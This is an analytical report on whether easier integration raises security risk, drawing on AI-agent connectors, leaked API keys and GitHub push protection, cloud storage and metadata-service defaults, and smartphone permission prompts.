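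Better models also make integration easier. Coding agents now help write most new MCP servers, and a model that can use a browser reliably doesn't need a connector for every site. The rise of general-purpose tools therefore has at least two plausible causes, easier integration and more capable models. A developer can add a browser server to a coding agent with a single command, which suggests that easy integration matters. But a browser isn't much use to a model that keeps clicking the wrong buttons, so capability probably matters as well.

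One way to separate these effects is to compare services that gained connectors at different times. Suppose one calendar service gets a one-click connector in April, a similar service gets one in August, and people use the same models with both. Between March and June, agent actions per 1,000 users rise from 10 to 40 on the first service and from 10 to 25 on the second. The second service has no connector yet, so its increase of 15 must come from better models or something else that affects both services. Subtracting that 15 from the first service's increase of 30 gives an estimated connector effect of 15 actions per 1,000 users. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

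Stein gives dates that would suit such a comparison. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Comparing Claude users with ChatGPT users would be difficult because the two products run on different models, so it would be better to compare several services within one product. But companies probably build connectors first for the services where they expect demand to grow fastest, so researchers would have to check that use of the services was following similar trends before the first connector arrived. A company could avoid this problem by giving the connector to a random group of users first.

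The answer might also change as models improve. A mailbox connector adds little until the model can write good emails, so the same connector could have a much larger effect in 2026 than in 2025. In that case, the growth can't be divided into fixed shares for cheaper integration and better models.

To measure risk, researchers would need to know what access people granted, what their agents did with it and how many incidents followed. They would also have to track new and existing users separately, because a rise in incidents per deployment after a connector was released could mean that new users were more careless or that existing users were giving their agents riskier work.

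No study appears to have tested whether easier integration leads to more agents, or riskier ones, being connected to live systems. The nearest is *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), which followed 850 employees for 12 weeks as they received, at different times, features that embedded an AI system in their work. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups balanced by department and earlier use of the tools. With more embedding, employees switched between applications 2.8 times an hour instead of 8.3, which the study links to faster adoption. This supports the idea that people use AI more when it takes less effort. But the friction in this experiment was switching between applications, and the outcome was adoption, so it can't show whether easier access to live systems leads to riskier use.

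Several studies of coding agents use difference-in-differences, which can estimate what happens to a project after it adopts an agent, but not whether cheaper integration caused the adoption. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) compares software projects that began using coding agents with similar projects that did not, and measures signs of poor design in their code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 509 projects that adopted agents, separating those that had stored configuration files for AI tools from those that had not.

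*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies the effect of better models. It tests whether developers at one company who used AI gained more after each new model release than those who did not. Comparing the two groups in the same month removes changes that affected everyone. The researchers also tried simply comparing all developers before and after each release, and tested this method on a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no launch. The made-up release also appeared to have an effect, because use of AI was already growing across the company. A rise in agent downloads after a new connector could likewise reflect growth that was already under way.

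## What do leaked API keys show about speed and carelessness?

Developers used API keys to connect programs to live systems long before they had AI agents, and they have often published those keys by accident. Companies that scan public code have counted these leaks for years, so there is a record of how leaks changed as software became quicker to write. The number of keys leaked each year has more than doubled since 2021. Most of the recent growth came from the larger amount of new code, because a given amount of code is about as likely to contain a key as it was before.

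### How a key becomes public

In a typical leak, a developer who wants a program to read a database takes a shortcut and pastes the password into the code. The program works, so the developer moves on to the next problem. Later the developer saves the work as a commit (a recorded set of changes) and pushes, or uploads, it to the project's repository on GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can read the password. Deleting the line afterwards doesn't remove the password from the repository, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

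A stranger with a leaked key for an AI model can run up a bill, and one with a database password may be able to copy or delete customer records. Attackers typically exploit exposed secrets within seconds, according to GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) describes a case in which attackers used valid Amazon credentials to encrypt a victim's stored files and then demanded a ransom.

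Agents create the same risk of leaks. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, a fast-growing open-source personal agent. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

### More code, at about the same rate

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% from 2024. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits from reporting large totals. The increase is less alarming because the report also shows public commits growing faster, by 43% to about 1.94 billion. That works out to about 14.8 secrets per thousand commits in 2025. The growth rates imply about 21.4 million secrets in 1.36 billion commits in 2024, or 15.8 per thousand, so the average rate fell by about 6%.

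A fall that small could easily come from how GitGuardian counts. It first put the 2024 total at 23.8 million, then lowered it to about 21 million after improving its filter for false alarms. The number of commits is uncertain too. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports nearly 1 billion commits in 2025, up 25%, about half of GitGuardian's count. If commits grew by only 25%, the leak rate rose by about 7%.

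*GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's own figures on the public pushes it screens. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the number of pushes grew 2.84-fold and the number containing secrets grew 2.59-fold. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes containing secrets. For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security, which also sells scanning, searched an August 2025 copy of 224 million public repositories and tested in July 2026 which credentials still worked. It found 11.09 working credentials per million files last changed in 2023, and 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025.

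| Measure | Period | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets per commit, both counted by GitGuardian | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |
| GitGuardian's secrets per commit counted by GitHub | 2024 to 2025 | +7% |
| Share of public pushes containing a secret, from Pogorelec | Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | −9%, no detectable trend |
| Working credentials per million files, from Truffle Security | 2023 to 2025 | +5% |

The increase in Truffle's data may not be real, because owners have had less time to revoke recent keys. None of the four rates changed by more than a tenth, while the volume of code grew by several times that much.

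The totals are much less certain. GitHub, which also sells secret scanning, counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, nearly twice GitGuardian's revised figure. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's total "a vendor measurement, not a census" because it depends on which secrets the scanner detects and how it treats duplicates. Finding a secret also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it.

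Academic studies confirm that leaks are common, but they are snapshots and can't show whether leaks are becoming more common. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study that detected 142,479 passwords in 64,045 repositories, and a survey in which 30.3% of developers had encountered a leak. Results also depend heavily on the scanner. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports that an open-source scanner flagged secrets in 19.2% of the Android projects it checked, whereas GitGuardian found secrets in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. Android projects may really leak more, but false alarms probably explain some of the gap. In a North Carolina State University comparison that GitHub often cites, 75% of the strings flagged by GitHub's scanner were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool.

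### Do AI coding tools make developers careless?

A steady average leak rate can hide a group with a much higher rate. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of 2025 commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But the Claude Code commits made up only 0.4% of public commits and 0.9% of the leaks, or about 258,000 secrets. The number of leaked secrets rose by 7.3 million that year. Even if none of those 258,000 would have leaked without Claude Code, they would explain less than 4% of the rise.

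The gap also doesn't show that the tool caused the leaks. GitGuardian suggests that AI coding attracts less experienced developers, who may ignore a model's warnings or tell it to put a key in the code. By its count, 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Suppose that beginners leak a secret in 4% of their commits and experienced developers in 1%, whatever tools they use. If beginners write 70% of the commits made with an AI tool and 15% of the others, the leak rates will be 3.1% and 1.45%. This is almost exactly the gap GitGuardian found, even though the tool has no effect on leaks in this example.

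From April 2025, commits made with Claude Code were on average about twice as long as the rest, so the leak rate per line may have been similar. GitGuardian identified Claude Code commits by the co-author line that Stein also looked for, so the comparison group included any that lacked it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers use agents disproportionately for bug fixes and maintenance, which may involve fewer new keys than starting a project does.

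The gap closed by the end of 2025. In GitGuardian's monthly figures, Claude Code commits peaked at 31 secrets per thousand in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, matching the human rate. These figures must be calculated differently from the yearly 3.2%, because a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, which was 3.1%. GitGuardian points out that the fall coincided with the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the users were also changing quickly, as the number of Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

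Agents have since become far more common, drafting 17% of GitHub's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). If code written with agents still leaked secrets at twice the normal rate, the share of pushes containing them should have started to rise by the middle of the year, but GitHub detected no rise. However, its figures cover only keys in formats it recognises, so they would not show an increase in leaked database passwords.

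Leaks of secrets for AI services grew much faster than leaks overall. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these secrets in 2025, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. This may only mean that many more people had such keys. If the number of keys in use doubled, an 81% rise in leaks would mean that developers had become slightly more careful with each one. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services that year, so it could identify some secrets as AI-related that it would previously have counted as generic.

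### The key in the setup guide

MCP is a clearer case of easy integration leading to leaks. An agent's application often reads a configuration file that lists the MCP servers to use and the settings for each. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, the protocol's first full year, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it tested them. The working secrets included database passwords and keys for Google services and web search.

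Many developers had followed the instructions on where to put the keys. GitGuardian found that setup guides for popular servers showed the key inside the configuration file. A guide for Figma, a design program, had users type the key into the command that starts the server, and examples for the PostgreSQL database included the username and password in the connection address. Anyone who followed such a guide and kept the file with the rest of the project could publish the key with a single push to a public repository.

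A safer guide would tell the reader to keep the key in a secrets manager, a program that stores keys and supplies them when needed. That adds a step, and people who write quick-start guides want as few steps as possible. They therefore make a security decision for everyone who copies the example, much as Google's Gmail guide sets the scopes for its readers. This affects many people because most MCP servers need a credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

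It is hard to say how many of the 24,008 secrets the guides account for. A fair test would compare leak rates for servers whose guides put the key in the file with those for similar servers whose guides don't, adjusting for the number of users. The MCP secrets are also less than 0.1% of GitGuardian's total for the year. But agents can also leak keys in ways that existing detectors don't cover. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that prepare an agent for a particular task. A skill's author can leave a password in the plain-language instructions, or write code that prints a key into the text the model reads.

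### What happened when GitHub blocked the push

GitHub's push protection adds deliberate friction at the point where a leaked key would become public. GitHub checks pushed code for strings that look like known types of key. If it finds one, it refuses the push and tells the developer what the secret is and where to find it. The developer can remove the secret and try again, or bypass the block by saying that it is a false alarm, that the secret is only for tests, or that they will fix it later. Choosing to fix it later leaves an alert open on the project, while the other two reasons close it.

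Bypassing GitHub's push protection is much less work than complying with it. To comply, the developer has to remove the secret from every commit that contains it, which GitGuardian (2024) describes as a source of "a lot of friction". GitHub made push protection free for public repositories in May 2023 and began turning it on by default at the end of February 2024. Users can still turn it off (GitHub, *Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, 2024).

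GitHub says push protection blocked millions of secrets in its first year as the default. Pogorelec reports that it stops about 30% of newly detected secrets, and that GitHub finds the other 70% only after they are exposed. It is unclear how many of those were exposed because someone bypassed the block. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a page where an organisation can see its own bypasses and the reasons for them, but GitHub doesn't appear to have published a platform-wide bypass rate.

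Truffle's data suggest that push protection works on the keys it covers, since the rate at which recognised types reached public code roughly halved. Even so, 199,843 of the 543,699 working credentials dated from after it became the default, and 51.8% of all the working credentials were of types it doesn't block under its normal settings.

GitHub deliberately leaves those types of secret out of push protection. *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) explains that the feature blocks only secrets it can identify with few false alarms, so that developers know a block is worth investigating. This is difficult with Google's keys because a Google Maps key, which is meant to appear in public web pages, begins with the same characters as a Gemini key, which lets whoever holds it spend the owner's money. Truffle found 33,343 working Google API keys that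 the block doesn't cover, along with 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB databases.

New services are another gap. Supabase, a database service popular with people who use AI to build apps, had about eleven times as many leaked secrets in 2025 as in 2024. GitHub added detectors for Supabase and other providers in March 2026, according to *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March*.

Blocking the types of secret that GitHub recognises should shift the remaining leaks towards other types, but GitGuardian's figures are weak evidence on whether this happened. Generic secrets (those that fit no particular service's format) fell from 54% of the total in 2024 to 45% in 2025, but GitGuardian added 105 detectors for specific services in 2025, which moved some secrets out of the generic group. Leaks of the recognised types fell relative to the amount of code, but the total still grew because there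 was so much more code. If a block stops 30% of leaks and the volume of code grows by 43% a year, one year's growth cancels the benefit (1.43 × 0.7 = 1.00).

GitHub has since tried to block more leaks. In October 2026 it announced an AI model that reads the surrounding code to spot passwords with no fixed format, and said this could more than double the number of secrets it blocks. A month earlier, GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) introduced an optional rule that keeps a change out of a project until someone has dealt with every secret alert it raises. Only people with special permission can bypass the rule, so a developer in a hurry may no longer be able to skip the check.

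### Keys that still work years later

A leaked key is dangerous until its owner revokes it, and most owners don't. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. A year earlier the figure was nearly 70%, so fewer than one in ten of the surviving keys stopped working during 2025. Pogorelec reports a more encouraging figure from GitHub, where manual revocation takes about 40 days on average, but that presumably covers only keys that somebody revoked.

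Some developers think they have fixed a leak when the key still works. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* tracked more than 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket. Most of the developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history. These steps hide the key from new readers, but anyone who has already copied it can still use it.

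Others know what to do but put it off. Pasting the key took a few seconds, but it may now be in several repositories, a build system and a colleague's settings. Revoking it breaks whatever still depends on it, so replacing it safely can mean tracking down every copy. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million email alerts to people who leaked secrets in 2025, but the alerts don't reduce the work of replacing a key.

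The company that issued a key can revoke it without waiting for the owner. GitHub passes many of the keys it finds to their issuers, and some issuers cancel them automatically. But GitHub doesn't require issuers to cancel keys, and doing so may break a paying customer's product. One Amazon key that Truffle found still worked in July 2026, though the file containing it was last changed in November 2009.

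## What do cloud misconfigurations show about defaults?

Companies can rent storage and computers from a cloud provider in minutes, and some have exposed private files by getting the settings wrong. Providers first responded with warnings and optional protections. Later they turned the protections on by default for new resources, and the safer settings became much more common. But older resources mostly kept their old settings, and there is only weak evidence that breaches fell.

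### How a storage bucket becomes public

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service. The best-known service is S3, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). To create a bucket, a customer picks an unused name and chooses whether the contents are private (the default) or public. The bucket gets its own web address, and if it is public, anyone who knows or guesses the name can read the files.

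A company that kept the same files on its own server would have spent weeks buying the machine, installing it and connecting it to the office network. During that time, a network administrator might have asked why customer records had to be reachable from the internet. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) points out that a cloud storage bucket's confidentiality depends on its operator choosing the right access settings. Cloud storage removed the incidental friction of setting up a server, and with it some of the chances for a colleague to object.

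According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, S3 buckets have always been private by default, so if a bucket is public, somebody made it public. They may have a good reason, such as publishing images for a website. But a developer might also open a whole bucket to share one file, or to get rid of an error message.

Strangers look for open buckets and find them quickly. Izhikevich and colleagues left 112 decoy buckets open on S3 for six months in 2022, and the first visitor came 40 minutes after they went up. Visitors from hundreds of internet addresses tried to download, delete or upload files, and some of the uploads were malicious scripts. In several cases, a visitor read a document from a decoy and used the information in it to try to break into a server.

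### Newer buckets were more often vulnerable

Nobody publishes a list of buckets, so researchers have to guess their names. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, treated this as a form of password cracking. They collected real bucket names from Bing, GitHub and records of web addresses that computers had looked up. Their program learned common patterns, such as a random string followed by "test", and generated new names to try. The reply to each guess showed whether the bucket existed and whether it was public.

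Researchers found 2.1 million cloud storage buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Judging by file names, 10.6% of the public ones held sensitive data, such as database copies or cryptographic keys.

The researchers could read the permissions of about 25,600 public S3 buckets. They counted a bucket as vulnerable if strangers could add files, delete files or change its permissions. Buckets created or last updated within the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier, and 1.6 times as likely as those from five years earlier.

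Cable and colleagues suggest that a lower barrier to entry was one likely cause, which would fit the idea that easier set-up brings in less careful users. But the rate stayed fairly stable at Google, where newcomers could also rent storage in minutes. That suggests a cause particular to Amazon, and the researchers mainly blame its permissions. S3 customers could allow or forbid more than 100 actions, compared with 14 at Google. Simpler permissions don't guarantee safety either, since one of Alibaba's three settings let anyone write to the bucket, and 70 of the 123 public Alibaba buckets with readable permissions allowed this.

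The fourfold gap may also overstate how much new customers' habits worsened. The oldest group contained only buckets that nobody had updated for ten years, and in that time owners could have deleted or repaired the worst ones.

### What warnings achieved

Some people who scan for open buckets try to help. When a bucket accepts uploads from strangers, they upload a file warning the owner of this. Cable and colleagues found 7,475 of these warnings in 4,769 public buckets. A month after their first scan, they checked which public buckets had become private or disappeared. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to have become private or disappeared as other public buckets last updated that year. Buckets with warnings from 2019 or earlier were less likely to have changed in either way than buckets without a warning, by a factor of up to seven.

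The researchers conclude that warnings work only in the short term. Another explanation is that the attentive owners had already left the sample. Suppose 100 owners get a warning and 40 of them close their buckets within a few months. A scan two years later will find only the other 60 buckets, many of whose owners have forgotten them or never look at the contents. Very few of these will be fixed, even though the warning worked on 40 owners. In either case, repeating the warning would probably do little for the buckets that remain. Cable and colleagues found that 46% of owners kept adding files after a stranger had written to their bucket, apparently without noticing.

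The researchers opened 35 decoy buckets on S3 and saw unsolicited traffic within a day, but AWS took four months to warn them that the buckets were public.

Publicity had a similarly short effect. The share of vulnerable S3 buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, when AWS launched Macie, a tool that looks for exposed sensitive data, and published several articles on S3 security. It began rising again within a year. In late 2018 AWS also introduced Block Public Access, which overrides settings that would make a bucket public. But customers had to turn it on, and vulnerable buckets were more common again by 2020. Like a warning, an optional protection helps only if the right person hears about it and acts.

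### Blocking public storage by default

AWS announced on 13 December 2022 that it would make the block the default for all new buckets. It began the change on 5 April 2023 and finished before the end of the month, according to AWS (2023). The web console already worked this way, so the change mattered most for buckets that customers create with scripts and other programs.

Customers can still make a new bucket public, but they have to remove the block first, which requires a separate permission. AWS refuses any attempt to grant public access before then, so a mistake that would once have exposed the files now produces an error. Someone who never wanted a public bucket may not know that the block exists.

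The best figures on how far the block has spread come from Datadog, which sells cloud security products and takes its data from its own customers. Firms that pay for monitoring may be more careful than others, so coverage across all of AWS could be lower. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the block covered 79% of S3 buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Datadog researcher Tafani-Dereeper (2025) describes adoption as "plateauing". The 2026 edition of *State of Cloud Security* doesn't report this figure.

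Datadog counted 1.5% of S3 buckets as public in 2023 and 1.48% in 2024, while the share covered by the full block rose from 73% to 79%. Under Datadog's definitions, a bucket with the full block can't be public, so all the public buckets were uncovered. They made up 5.6% of uncovered buckets in 2023 (1.5 out of 27) and 7.0% in 2024 (1.48 out of 21). The extra coverage therefore went almost entirely to buckets that were private anyway.

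New private buckets should at least have lowered the share of buckets that are public. If the number of buckets grows by 20% and none of the new ones is public, the share falls from 1.5% to 1.25%. The actual share didn't fall, so customers may have kept making some new buckets public on purpose, or Datadog's mix of customers may have changed.

Even with a stable share, the default could have helped by preventing accidents and leaving only buckets that people meant to publish. Datadog excludes buckets set up as websites but otherwise counts a bucket of product photos the same as one full of medical records. The limited evidence on contents isn't encouraging. CIO Dive reports that Tenable, another security vendor, found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets in scans from October 2024 to March 2025. That is close to the share in *Stratosphere*, although the two used different methods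 and many of the buckets Tenable scanned may predate the new default.

The figures for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, look better. The share of storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in the year to September 2024. Datadog attributes the drop partly to Microsoft's blocking of public access on new storage accounts, which began in November 2023. But new accounts alone could have nearly halved the share only if the total number of containers had almost doubled. Unless the sample changed, owners probably also blocked public access to some older containers.

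### The metadata service

AWS changed another default to protect the virtual machines that companies rent. A program on one of these machines often needs to reach other services, such as the company's storage. AWS supplies temporary credentials for this through the instance metadata service, which programs on the machine can query at a fixed address.

An attacker can't reach that address from outside but may be able to trick a program on the machine into fetching it. Suppose a website shows a preview of any link a visitor submits. The attacker submits the address of the metadata service, the website fetches it, and the preview contains the machine's credentials. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* cites the breach of the bank Capital One as an example of this technique.

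The safer version of the service, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a session token and attach it to later requests. A website that only fetches links usually can't do this. But AWS left the old version running, so a machine has the full protection only if its owner switches the old version off.

AWS changed the defaults gradually, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) and AWS (2024) describe.

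| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | AWS launches IMDSv2 as an option |
| March 2023 | Amazon Linux 2023, a version of AWS's operating system, uses it by default |
| November 2023 | Machines that customers launch through the console's quick start accept only IMDSv2 |
| March 2024 | Customers can make it the default for every new machine in an account, region by region |
| Mid-2024 (planned) | Newly released types of machine accept only IMDSv2 by default |

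Datadog's *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) reports that owners enforced IMDSv2 on 21% of machines in 2023 and 32% in 2024. By October 2025 the figure was about half, according to Tafani-Dereeper. Enforcement took about four years to reach a fifth of machines while it was mostly optional, then more than doubled in two years as the defaults changed. Owners were also becoming more aware of the risk, so the defaults may not explain the whole increase.

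Differences by machine age suggest that defaults deserve a good part of the credit for IMDSv2 enforcement. In September 2024, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks enforced IMDSv2, compared with only 10% of those more than a year old. The figure for new machines was still below half because AWS had changed the default for only some ways of launching a machine. A company that launched machines from an old image or script could keep getting the old setting.

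Most owners of unprotected machines didn't seem to need the old version. Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks and concluded that their owners could have enforced it without breaking anything. Only 32% of machines enforced it, so about 38% still accepted the old kind of request for no apparent benefit. However, a two-week period could miss a program that runs once a month.

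To make sure, somebody has to find out which programs still use the old version and which team owns them, then get that team to update and redeploy them. In a large company with many programs on each machine, this can be a substantial project. According to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, the account-wide enforcement setting stops new machines from launching with the old version but doesn't affect existing machines that already allow it, so companies still have to do this work themselves.

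### How a default spreads

A default can reach customers who ignore warnings because it doesn't need their attention. But if it applies only to new resources, it spreads only as fast as customers add or replace them. Suppose 20% of resources have a safer setting, every new resource gets it, and the total number stays constant. After one year, coverage would reach 60% for virtual machines if customers replaced half of them, but only 24% for storage buckets if customers replaced 5%. Real replacement rates may be quite different, but companies often rebuild machines from a stored image, while they usually keep a bucket as long as somebody wants its files.

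Providers could change the old resources too, but doing so would break some customers' products. A company may have served its website's images from a public bucket since 2015, and the provider can't easily tell that bucket from one that somebody opened by mistake. With a new resource, nothing depends on the unsafe setting yet, so the customer discovers the restriction while building the product rather than when a running product breaks.

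Customers can also switch these defaults off. AWS lets them turn the old metadata service back on without restarting the machine, and remove the block from a bucket. This weakens the protection, since someone following an outdated setup guide may undo it without understanding why it was there. But it also reduces displacement, because a developer who needs a public bucket can make an exception on S3 and has little reason to move the files to a personal account. Under a default-deny rule for agent connectors, the developer has to wait for someone else's permission.

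### Did breaches fall?

Wider use of a safer setting doesn't necessarily mean fewer breaches. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers got in through a misconfiguration in 29.4% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 21% in the second. Google thinks automated guardrails made configuration errors harder to exploit. However, Google sells cloud services and benefits from showing that its protections work.

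These are shares of incidents, so they could fall even if the number of misconfiguration breaches did not. If 29 of 100 incidents began with a misconfiguration in the first half of the year, and the other kinds then rose from 71 to 109, the same 29 incidents would make up 21% of the new total. Software exploits did increase in that period. Google also suggests that the guardrails pushed attackers towards software flaws. If so, some of the breaches that the guardrails prevented may have happened through those flaws instead.

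Leaks from public storage haven't stopped. Tafani-Dereeper lists medical records, database backups and financial records among the data companies exposed in 2025. A better test of the S3 default would compare buckets created shortly before April 2023 with those created shortly after. The two groups would be almost the same age and hold similar data, so a lower rate of accidental leaks in the newer group would be good evidence that the default worked.

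### Keys that Azure creates in advance

Defaults can spread a risky setting just as easily. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, compares how organisations connect their software to AI models that run on the three main clouds. A program can identify itself with a long-lived key or a short-lived credential that the cloud issues to it. The long-lived key is easier to set up, but it can end up in public code, as the leaked keys that GitGuardian counts did.

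When a customer sets up Azure's AI service, Azure automatically creates long-lived keys. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini also offer long-lived keys, but Datadog doesn't describe either as creating them automatically.

| Service | What Datadog measured | Share of organisations using the service |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Foundry | Leave the automatic keys in place | 97% |
| Google Gemini | Use long-lived Gemini keys | Nearly half |
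| Amazon Bedrock | Use Bedrock keys | 17% |

The comparison is informative because the three groups do much the same thing, calling an AI model from a program, in the same year and with the same two basic options. Azure customers have to act to remove the key, and almost none do. This fits the slow progress on older AWS machines, where many owners also kept a risky setting they didn't seem to need.

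But the 97% and the 17% measure different things. The Azure figure includes every organisation where the keys exist and work, even if it never uses them, while the other two figures include only organisations that use keys. If some Azure customers ignore the keys that Azure makes for them, the gap in actual use is smaller than 80 percentage points. An unused key is also less likely to leak, because nobody has pasted it into a program.

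The customers may differ too. Datadog also looked at organisations that release software to the cloud through GitHub's automation service, and found that 54% of those on AWS used only short-lived credentials, compared with 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure. The clouds come in the same order as in the AI comparison, which suggests that customers' habits, or the tools on each cloud, explain part of the difference. The gap between Gemini and Bedrock also shows that the use of keys can vary widely for reasons other than automatic creation.

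Researchers could remove some of these differences by studying organisations that use both Azure and AWS, and counting how often their programs sign in to each AI service with a long-lived key. If Microsoft stopped creating the keys automatically, researchers could also compare customers who set up the Azure service just before the change with those who set it up just after.

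## What do phone app permissions show about asking users?

A safer default protects users who never think about it, but a permission prompt works only if users pay attention and know what to refuse. Most Android users ignored the permissions they saw when installing an app, and when apps later began asking while running, users granted most requests. Apps' access to text messages and call logs fell much further when Google made developers justify it. But apps have obtained protected data without permission, and some tracking continued by other methods after Apple restricted it.

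### Permissions at installation

Before installing an app on an early Android phone, the user saw a list of what the app could use, such as the camera or text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 different permissions.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read and understood these lists. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. One had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten skipped them but knew they were there, and ten didn't know the page listed any.

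Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. This was a strict test, because some questions had several correct choices and respondents had to pick them all. But in the lab study, the researchers asked a more practical question. They showed people the permissions of an app they already used and asked whether it could send text messages without their knowledge, and only 9 of the 25 answered correctly.

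Android's wording caused some of the confusion. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

The lists still helped a minority. Five of the 25 people could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few expert users could protect everyone else by writing bad reviews of apps that ask for too much.

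### What users would have refused

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected resources. In about three-quarters of these requests, the user had no sign that the app was running. The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 more sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked the access.

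Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the access. One participant, for example, couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see running and 43% from apps in the background. Users can't express this preference with a single answer at installation, because they may want to share their location with a map app only while they are looking at it.

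Asking users every time would be impractical. Even if the phones had asked only when an app was about to get sensitive data, each would have shown an average of 5,111 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds.

### Asking at first use

Android 6.0 adopted a compromise that iPhones already used. The phone asks while the app is running, but only the first time the app needs each kind of access. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and asked about their reasons immediately after they answered a prompt. Participants accepted 84% of requests. They refused 23% of requests for the microphone and 10% of those for the calendar. They often based their decision on whether they expected the app to need the access.

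The overall refusal rate of 16% is less than half the 35% that Wijesekera and colleagues found. First-use prompts often appear while someone is using the app, so the 29% for visible apps is a fairer comparison. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would have refused than to actually refuse, which may disable a feature you want. People in the later study were comfortable with only 90% of the permissions they granted. Adding the other 10% of grants to the refusals suggests that about 24% of requests were unwelcome, which is much closer to 29%.

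Users have often made up their minds before they see a prompt. Bugiel describes interviews with 19 Android users in the United States whose decisions depended on things like the type of app and where they had heard about it. Moving the question also didn't stop users from misunderstanding permissions. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which surveyed 1,559 people, found several common misunderstandings under the newer system.

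When a phone asks for permission at first use, it applies the answer to later requests, which keeps prompts rare. But someone who shares their location to find the nearest bus stop may not expect the app to keep checking it with the screen off. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes software that learns when circumstances have changed and asks again only then.

### How attention fades

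Even people who read prompts at first may stop. In the study by Felt and colleagues, three of the people who skipped the permissions said they used to look at them. This decline in attention to a repeated prompt is called habituation.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation as it developed. Each of 15 people lay in a brain scanner at the same time every day for five days and looked at computer security warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and another 20 varied in colour, symbol or animation. Each warning appeared four times a day.

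Activity in brain areas that process images fell as the warnings were repeated. Participants' eyes paused on an average of 9.1 spots on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People can look less closely at a warning and still make the right decision, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students chose and installed apps from an online store the researchers had built. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or recording sound at any time, and checked that they knew the list.

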